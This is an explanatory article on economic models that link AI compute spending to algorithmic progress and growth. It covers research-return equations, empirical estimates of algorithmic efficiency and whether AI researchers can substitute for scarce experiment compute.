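# How economic models of AI-driven research treat returns to compute and the case for very large AI investment

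## How the models link compute spending to economic output

Economic models of AI-driven research are sets of equations that link spending on computing hardware to progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and that progress to economic growth. Economists and AI forecasters build them partly to forecast how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research on AI. They also use some of these models to estimate how much investment in AI makes sense, and the estimates can reach trillions of dollars a year.

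Nearly all of these models centre on compute, meaning either the amount of calculation that chips perform or the chips themselves. Money buys compute, which is used to build and run AI systems, and those systems take over tasks that people used to do, including AI research. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. Modellers mostly agree on this loop but disagree about how strongly each step affects the next.

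### A short history

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones modeled growth as driven by research, with a long-run rate that still depends on factors outside the model, such as population growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) under which AI-driven automation could make growth accelerate or even explode.

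Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, linked a growth model to the compute needed to train AI, and simulated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, added a hypothetical planner who chooses how much to invest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended the theory to an economy with several research sectors that speed one another up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divided the feedback loop into steps that researchers could measure separately, and listed the data AI companies would have to publish to make this possible.

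### From a dollar to a better model

Each link in the circle is a production function, a rule that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs. Suppose a workshop's output is the square root of the product of its workers and machines, so that four workers with nine machines make six units. Economists describe such a rule by its elasticities, the percentage change in output when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. In the workshop, 1% more machines gives about 0.5% more output, an elasticity of 0.5. The workshop also has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. With four workers, the tenth machine adds 0.32 units of output and the hundredth adds 0.10.

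Elasticities are a natural way to describe a feedback loop because they multiply. Cunningham and colleagues treat the strength of a loop as the product of the elasticities along it. Four elasticities of 0.9 give a strength of 0.66, while four of 1.1 give 1.46, so small disagreements about each elasticity can produce a large disagreement about the strength of the loop.

Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when Epoch AI built its model, cost about 30,000 dollars and performed around 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) a second. *GATE* therefore calculates that a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. That price applies to small purchases. A large training cluster also needs cooling, power, fast connections between chips and specialised staff. When orders increase worldwide at the same time, strain on the semiconductor supply chain raises the cost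 per unit.

The owner of the compute can use it in three ways:

- Experiment compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas and do not produce a released model.
- Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model.
- Inference compute runs models after training, either for customers or as AI researchers inside the laboratory.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. Epoch AI's *GATE* divides compute only between training and inference and treats research spending as a separate sum of money, so it cannot represent a shortage of experiment compute as its own constraint.

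Training is a fixed cost because a company can copy the finished model as often as it likes, but each use of a copy requires inference compute. More inference can partly substitute for more training, because a model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer or makes many attempts. In an example from *GATE*, a hundredfold increase in inference expands the range of problems a model can solve as much as a tenfold larger training run would. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten, and further gains then require a larger training run.

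Research has its effect through algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic training objective of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. This measure is narrow, and they note that a fuller account would include what models can do after that training.

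Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting model, assumed that algorithms and hardware would both improve at a steady exponential rate, regardless of research spending. Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that he replaced this assumption with equations like those Jones used, in which progress depends on research spending and past discoveries affect how hard the next one is. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single index of research effort. Two of them, writing for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, say the most uncertain relationship in the model is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress.

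Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so ten units of compute count as thirty if algorithms become three times as efficient. Davidson treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. If algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year, FLOP per dollar rises 1.5 times and the budget doubles, effective compute grows sixfold. Better algorithms raise the value of every chip already in a data centre, whereas better chip designs help only those who buy new chips.

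### From a better model to economic output

More effective compute makes AI more capable, and the models translate capability into a share of tasks that AI can do. This step is the most speculative. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, a training run of 10³² FLOP would produce AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough for all of them. That is a gap of a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. His evidence was indirect, such as how abilities vary with brain size across animals and how benchmark scores rise with training compute. Epoch AI's model, like Davidson's, assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough effective compute.

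Davidson illustrates how much output automation adds with a simplified case in which AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. AI at least matches that increase on its own tasks, so total output doubles. Companies can run far more AI workers than there are people, so output on the automated tasks can go much higher still, but total output cannot rise as much because the economy still needs the tasks that people do.

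The elasticity of substitution determines this limit. It measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of two-thirds, a 10% change in relative price shifts the ratio by only about 7%. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

Davidson's parameters imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds. At that value, unlimited AI labour multiplies output by at most about 2 if it can do 20% of tasks, 8 if it can do half, and 64 if it can do 75%. These limits depend heavily on the elasticity. With half the tasks automated, the limit falls to 2 if the elasticity is near zero, and there is no limit if it is one or higher. Davidson acknowledged that his evidence for the elasticity was weak. His full model also includes tasks that only machines and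 equipment can perform, and his "wild guess" was that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work, but with no extra equipment, would raise world output about sixfold.

Davidson's doubling also depends on displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. Users of Epoch AI's *GATE* can choose between this assumption and one in which workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force permanently.

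The feedback loop is complete when part of the new output is spent on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can mean a country's gross domestic product (GDP) or a single AI company's revenue. They note that the smaller, company-level loop already operates, since better models bring in more money and the company buys more chips. For now, however, outside investors rather than customers finance most of what AI laboratories spend, so better models increase next year's budget largely by raising investors' expectations.

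### Laboratory models and economy-wide models

Some models stop short of the wider economy and treat better algorithms as the output. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, which assumes that AI can already do all AI research. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If efficiency doubles, chips that ran 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000.

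*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop but adds that research needs compute for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either may slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the simple model for counting only the total quantity of research labour, which implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which lets a laboratory run more AI labour on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which widens the range of tasks it can do.

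Laboratory models are the right tool for studying whether AI progress can speed itself up, and they need few assumptions about the rest of the world. They can estimate how much faster algorithms would improve if a laboratory had twice the chips, but they don't put a monetary value on that improvement, so they can't show whether the chips were worth buying. Success in the laboratory also may not carry over to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, a task where results are easy to check, while the broader abilities that customers pay for improve much more slowly.

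Economy-wide models link compute spending to output and consumption, so they measure costs and benefits in the same unit. This is necessary for a recommendation about investment, but not sufficient. Davidson's 2023 model tracks world GDP but doesn't give an optimal level of spending, because he assumed how spending would grow. He assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that worldwide spending on AI chips would then double about every three years. He based that pace on the growth of the semiconductor industry, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. This is a forecast of what investors will spend, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that they should spend that much.

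To move from a forecast to an optimum, *GATE* assumes a benevolent planner who divides each year's output among consumption, compute, research and ordinary capital such as factories, so as to maximise the present value of consumption over time. Each dollar spent on chips reduces consumption today, so the planner invests until the last dollar yields just enough later consumption to make up for that loss. At a discount rate of 5% a year, for instance, a dollar invested now has to return at least $1.63 of consumption if the benefit arrives in ten years.

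Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, so the resulting figure is an optimum for the whole economy. A company that captures only part of the gains from its research would stop investing sooner, and the model has an optional setting to simulate this. Unlike any real investor, the planner in the standard version also has perfect foresight about what compute will achieve.

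Under these assumptions and the default settings, the planner immediately puts a fifth of world output, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year, into AI development. In its announcement of the model, Epoch AI lists this among the "unrealistic predictions" and attributes them to the assumption that AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour in every task, when in practice much of that work would also require equipment such as robots.

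## How much progress a given research effort produces

The investment that these models recommend depends on how much algorithms improve when a laboratory does more research. Most modellers describe this link with an equation from Jones's 1995 paper, which economists call the Jones law of motion:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per unit of time. R is the index of research effort. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale, so the interesting parts of the equation are the exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi).

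λ measures the loss from parallel work. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress. If it is 0.5, twice the effort yields only 1.41 times as much, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ is at most 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis of earlier estimates that found this loss to be fairly large.

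φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. What matters here is proportional improvement, such as halving the compute needed for a task, so it helps to divide both sides of the equation by A. The growth rate of efficiency is then θ × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is 1, a team of fixed size can keep doubling efficiency at a steady pace. If φ is below 1, each doubling is harder than the last. At φ = 0, for example, the team's growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. If φ is above 1, ideas get easier to find and the same team speeds up without any help.

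Some older assumptions are special cases of this equation. Bio Anchors assumes that efficiency grows at a fixed rate regardless of spending, which corresponds to λ = 0 and φ = 1. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, both exponents equal 1, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate.

### The return to research

Nobody can observe λ or φ directly, but in steady growth a simple ratio reveals how they combine. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. The derivation takes four steps:

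1. The law of motion gives g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(φ−1).
2. Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln R − (1−φ) ln A.
3. Over time, ln R rises at the rate g_R and ln A at the rate g_A, so ln g_A changes at the rate λ g_R − (1−φ) g_A.
4. In steady growth g_A is constant, so this rate of change is zero. Therefore λ g_R = (1−φ) g_A, and g_A / g_R = λ / (1−φ).

This last quantity is the return to research. Step 3 shows why growth settles at a steady rate when φ is below 1. Growing effort pushes the growth rate up, while the increasing difficulty of new ideas pulls it down. Suppose λ is 0.5, φ is 0.75 and effort grows by 10% a year. The upward push is 0.5 × 10, or 5. If efficiency also grows by 10% a year, the downward pull is only (1 − 0.75) × 10, or 2.5, so growth speeds up. It stops speeding up when efficiency grows by 20% a year, because the downward pull is then also 5. The return is 2, so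 in the long run each doubling of effort doubles efficiency twice.

The same return can come from very different exponents, so the return alone doesn't determine how abruptly progress would speed up after a sudden increase in research effort. If AI multiplies research effort by 100 overnight, progress at first runs 100 times as fast with λ = 1 and φ = 0, but only about 3.2 times as fast with λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.75, although the return is 1 in both cases. The hundredfold speed-up also fades much sooner, because each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate when φ = 0.

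### Evidence from the wider economy and from software

The best-known estimate of the return comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For the whole US economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the output from a given quantity of labour and capital. They measured effort by a rough count of researchers, which they calculated by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college.

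From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, for a ratio of about 0.27. The economists' central estimate, which assumes that λ is 1, was 0.32. At these growth rates, productivity rose about 2.5-fold over the period and research effort almost 30-fold, so steady growth took more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where a fixed research team would also have produced slower and slower growth.

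Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the productivity data with a version of the law that allows for random fluctuations. They got a similar return, about 0.25, but found only weak evidence that research effort affected productivity at all. The two series rise so closely together that 66 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for separating λ from φ. A model in which effort has no effect did not fit significantly worse (p = 0.13). The data alone therefore don't establish a return of about 0.3, though that figure is reasonable for someone who already believes, on other grounds, that this measure of research drives productivity.

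Software offers a closer comparison with AI, and sometimes better records. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, log its improvements and the tests they run. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. From their full statistical fit, however, they estimated a return of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

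The gap is so large because the ratio of growth rates equals the return only when growth is steady. With the exponents from the full fit, 23% annual growth in effort would sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. By that estimate, Stockfish was improving much faster than its long-run pace and was due to slow down. Dividing two growth rates could be misleading for AI too, because AI laboratories are new and have expanded very quickly.

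The same researchers had only a single average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They combined each rate with a deliberately vague prior, or starting guess, about the exponents, and measured effort by the number of authors who published in each field.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Estimated return (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
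| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Logic (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

These central estimates are all well above the figure for the American economy, which suggests that software research has had better returns than research in general. But the ranges are wide, and for three of the four fields they include values both above and below 1, an important threshold in models of self-sustaining acceleration. Measuring effort by counting authors also leaves out the compute used in experiments. If that compute grew faster than the number of authors, total effort grew faster than the estimates assume and the true returns are lower. Causation may also run in the other direction, with researchers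 joining a field because it is already making progress.

### How fast AI algorithms have improved

For AI itself, the most widely used estimate of g_A comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyses about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 using published scores on standard tests of text prediction. They started from a scaling law, an equation in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) and more training data. They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, and estimated how quickly their weight had to grow to fit the scores.

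The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew a little under threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing between roughly 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study.

Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They left out later training and techniques such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Both have become much more important since 2023, and estimates that cover the whole process tend to be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list 3.5 times a year from Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025), and 10 times a year from Anson Ho's 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver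 of AI progress*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6 times a year for modern models, but uses a more cautious 3 in its own projection.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper selects models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The trend line through these models implies efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year. This is how fast developers reduce the training compute needed for an existing capability. Progress at the frontier may be slower, since developers who are catching up can copy methods that others have already proved.

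At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress of only about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. The low and high figures count different things as algorithmic progress, so they don't strictly contradict each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it required much more inference. A study that includes that switch will find faster progress than one that ends before it.

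Even agreement between estimates can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the halving time: 8 months, from a statistical study of pre-training by Ho and colleagues; 6 months, from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and 7.5 months, from falling prices for open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The guess and the price trend only weakly confirm the study's estimate.

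The data on training compute have also got worse, because outside researchers have only uncertain estimates for models released since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried another approach, comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute at different dates. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on the study's scale, depending on the compute level, with a median of about 0.4.

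### From rates of progress to a return

A modeller also needs the growth rate of research effort to turn any of these figures into a return. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of researchers, experiment compute and research inference, weighting each by its share of spending because a laboratory that minimises its costs spends more on the inputs that contribute more. Staff at frontier laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If a third of spending went on staff growing 2.5-fold and the rest on compute growing 3.3-fold, effort would triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the true shares, but they also settle on a tripling.

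The return is then the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which effort grows each year. The logarithms are needed because the derivation uses continuous growth rates. For the estimate by Ho and colleagues, this gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

| Estimate of progress | Efficiency multiplies each year by | Return if effort triples each year |
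|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier training runs | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.00 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 | 1.14 |
| Anson Ho (2026) | 10 | 2.10 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 2.52 |

The two rates for Gundlach and colleagues are the ones Cunningham and colleagues quote. A revised version of the Gundlach paper gives about 2.1 for frontier runs, which would make the return 0.68.

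The return varies by a factor of almost seven depending on which estimate is used. Even within the confidence interval that Ho and colleagues report for a single estimate, it runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. The growth rate of effort matters just as much. If efficiency tripled each year, the return would be 1.6 with effort doubling, 1 with effort tripling, and 0.7 with effort growing fivefold.

There are good reasons to doubt the tripling. The efficiency figure of 3 describes progress from 2012 to 2023, when researchers around the world contributed ideas, while the staff figure of 3 comes from a few fast-growing companies in more recent years. If the worldwide research community is the right measure and it grew more slowly, the return is higher than 1. Effort may also have stopped growing steadily. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference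 had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies much faster growth in research effort today, but they keep the tripling because inference probably still makes up a small share of spending. A return of 1 is therefore a reasonable placeholder, but weak evidence for or against a huge investment.

### Progress that depends on scale

These calculations all treat algorithmic efficiency as a single number that multiplies compute. That makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found it fails for the most important advances of the past decade.

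The researchers took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older versions one at a time. They measured how much more compute the network needed after each replacement to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes starting from an LSTM (the older type of network that Transformers replaced) reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings.

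Adding published estimates for improvements that weren't tested, such as better data, brings the total gain for small runs to less than 100-fold. Earlier work by Ho and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Even a 100-fold gain over those eleven years would average only about 1.5-fold a year.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one that required a larger run, so the benefit of this one invention almost quadrupled with scale, without any new idea. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching to an early form of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

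A second scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Developers had been using too little data, and correcting this gave another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Multiplying these two gains by a factor of about 2.6, from improvements that work equally well at any scale, gives a total of roughly 3,360. The two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

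These totals involve a long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM trend would considerably change the result at 2023 budgets. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. But the Transformer's advantage already grew within the range tested, so the basic pattern doesn't depend on the extrapolation. The earlier study doesn't contradict this pattern either. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the benefit of scale could change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose.

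This makes it less clear what a rate of algorithmic progress means. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, called mixture-of-experts, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Compared with an LSTM given the same compute, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the improvement saves a constant factor of 2, so efficiency doesn't grow. Both comparisons are correct, but the growth relative to the LSTM looks like rapid research progress even though it comes from increasing compute.

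Economic models therefore can't treat algorithms and compute as interchangeable. Much of the progress that modellers credit to researchers may have come from larger training runs, and that progress would stop if the runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula, in which capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, is wrong for progress so far. They illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless the laboratory gets more compute.

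If the real world is close to this, the return of 0.37 from small runs is a better guide than the return of 1 to what automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Limits on compute could also slow the discovery of new algorithms, because an idea that helps only in large runs may show little benefit in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. While compute was growing quickly, laboratories had little reason to perfect small training runs they would soon outgrow. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could turn to methods that get more out of a fixed compute budget, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency of inventors to work on whatever current conditions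 reward.

The reply is plausible, because Gundlach and colleagues tested methods that became standard as the industry scaled up. Their modest results for small runs don't show how much a determined search for small-scale methods would find. But there is no comparable record of such a search succeeding. A modeller who assumes that automated researchers could keep up the historical pace on fixed compute is relying on a shift towards small-scale methods that nobody has yet observed at a frontier laboratory.

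## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute

The Jones law of motion combines researchers and experiment compute into a single number for research effort. This becomes a problem once AI systems can do research, because a laboratory could then have millions of extra researchers long before it had many more chips. The extra researchers will speed up progress a great deal if good researchers can learn the same things from fewer experiments, but most of them will be waiting for chips if every idea needs a large test run.

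Economists usually describe such a combination with a constant-elasticity function, in which the elasticity of substitution stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Whitfill and Wu write research effort R as:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, the research work done by people or AI systems. γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

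When σ is below 1, the power on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, so effort can't rise above K × γ^(σ/(σ−1)). With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, that ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, but its limit is the Cobb-Douglas function, R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Extra labour can then raise research effort without limit, but with diminishing returns, and a hundredfold rise in labour gives ten times the effort. Above 1, labour can replace compute altogether. At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory that lost all its chips would keep a quarter of its research effort, which is hard to believe of a field that depends on experiments.

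The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when compute stays at 1 and the weights are equal.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

Elasticities of substitution of 0.8 and 1 give similar results with ten times the labour, but the results differ ninefold with 10,000 times the labour. Losses from parallel work reduce the gains further. If λ is 0.5, sixteen times the effort initially only quadruples the pace of progress.

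A ceiling on how much research effort extra labour can add is also a reason to buy chips. Near that ceiling, effort rises in proportion to compute, so doubling the chips doubles the effort. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 and the two have equal weights, doubling the chips raises effort by only 41%.

The results depend heavily on the weights. If a laboratory minimises its costs, the weight on compute, γ, equals compute's share of research spending at the starting point. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at 59% to 75% for OpenAI in 2024. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.8 falls from 16 to about 5. Even at an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold rise in labour gives only 4.6 times the effort.

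Ho and Whitfill conclude that if only labour grows and the elasticity is 1, the return to research falls to a third of what it would be if compute grew too. This brings all their central estimates of the return for AI software below 1.

### What laboratories bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the purchases of AI laboratories. Suppose that compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with compute will then buy much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. For a laboratory that minimises the cost of its research, the formula implies:

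ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of human researchers, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of a line fitted through the data estimates the elasticity. The method assumes that AI systems did no research before 2025, so it treats all cognitive labour in the data as human.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the year ranges they list add up to 25. They gave each lab its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the slope. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a lab to use about 28% more compute per researcher.

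In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near frontier scale, because researchers may need larger experiments to find out what will work as released models get larger. This number is the laboratory's research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. A laboratory with equal research and training compute can run one full-scale experiment, or 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of that scale if those are just as informative.

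Adding training compute to the regression lowers the estimated elasticity to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers contribute nothing without a matching number of large experiments.

The same purchases can support both results. Suppose that compute halves in price relative to wages and a laboratory quadruples its compute per researcher. Compute use has risen by a larger factor than its price fell, so the elasticity is ln 4 / ln 2, or 2. Now suppose that frontier training runs grew eightfold over the same years. An experiment at a given fraction of frontier scale then costs four times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can afford half as many per researcher. The number of experiments has fallen by a smaller factor than their price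 rose, so the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5.

### An assumed ratio in the data

Which version is right depends partly on how much research compute laboratories had, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to all four laboratories in every year. They call this a significant limitation and warn that the estimate for near-frontier experiments "could be badly wrong" as a result.

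The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute undermines that version, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, inside the quantity to be explained. After it cancels out, the regression relates headcount to relative prices for a given amount of training compute. An estimate near zero then shows that headcount barely moved with relative prices, but it doesn't measure how many experiments anyone ran. The same overlap partly explains why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

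Other estimates put experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, but if that error were the same every year, it would affect only the constant in the regression. A change in the ratio over the decade would be a serious problem. In the made-up example, the two elasticities would be 3 and 0 if the true ratio of research to training compute had doubled, while if it had halved, both would be exactly 1 and the disagreement would disappear.

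The other data are rough too. Whitfill and Wu calculated training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models, so their totals leave out runs that led to no listed release. Their method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of research compute for 2023 and 2024, worth roughly $30 million, while Ho and Whitfill use $1 billion for 2024 alone. Headcounts include sales and support staff. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, but most of the rest come from job postings and salary websites.

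Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. That holds for the near-frontier version, where the estimates stay close to zero or fall below it, but it is less true of the other version. There, restricting the data to 2020 and later gives an elasticity of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, while calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89. Because 0.89 is below 1, adding researchers alone would raise research effort to at most about 270 times its starting level, assuming equal weights on researchers and compute.

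The method also assumes that a laboratory can hire as many researchers as it wants at the going wage. Companies that double or triple their staff each year may find good researchers hard to get at any price, and would then buy more compute than the formula predicts.

Whitfill and Wu's argument for the first version is that it has better data. For the second, they argue that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate if raw compute were the right input. But they measure research compute as training compute divided by three, so any error in that ratio could produce the same change. A year later, they joined Cunningham and other colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. That seems fair, since neither estimate is good enough for a model used to recommend an investment.

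### Small tests against tests near the frontier

Without good data from AI laboratories, some researchers have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited a 2014 study in which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With that elasticity and equal weights on researchers and compute, research on fixed compute would reach at most about five times its current pace, however many AI researchers a laboratory had.

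Tom Davidson disputes this use of factory data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of rapid AI progress. He puts economic estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, with ceilings from about 2 to 100. His own best guess for AI research is 0.83 to 1. An earlier Forethought report by Davidson and Daniel Eth assumed 1, which he now thinks was probably a little too high.

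Some of his reasons concern the economic estimates, which come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could raise labour by many factors of ten. The estimates also usually cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and the measured elasticity rises. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work like this in days or weeks.

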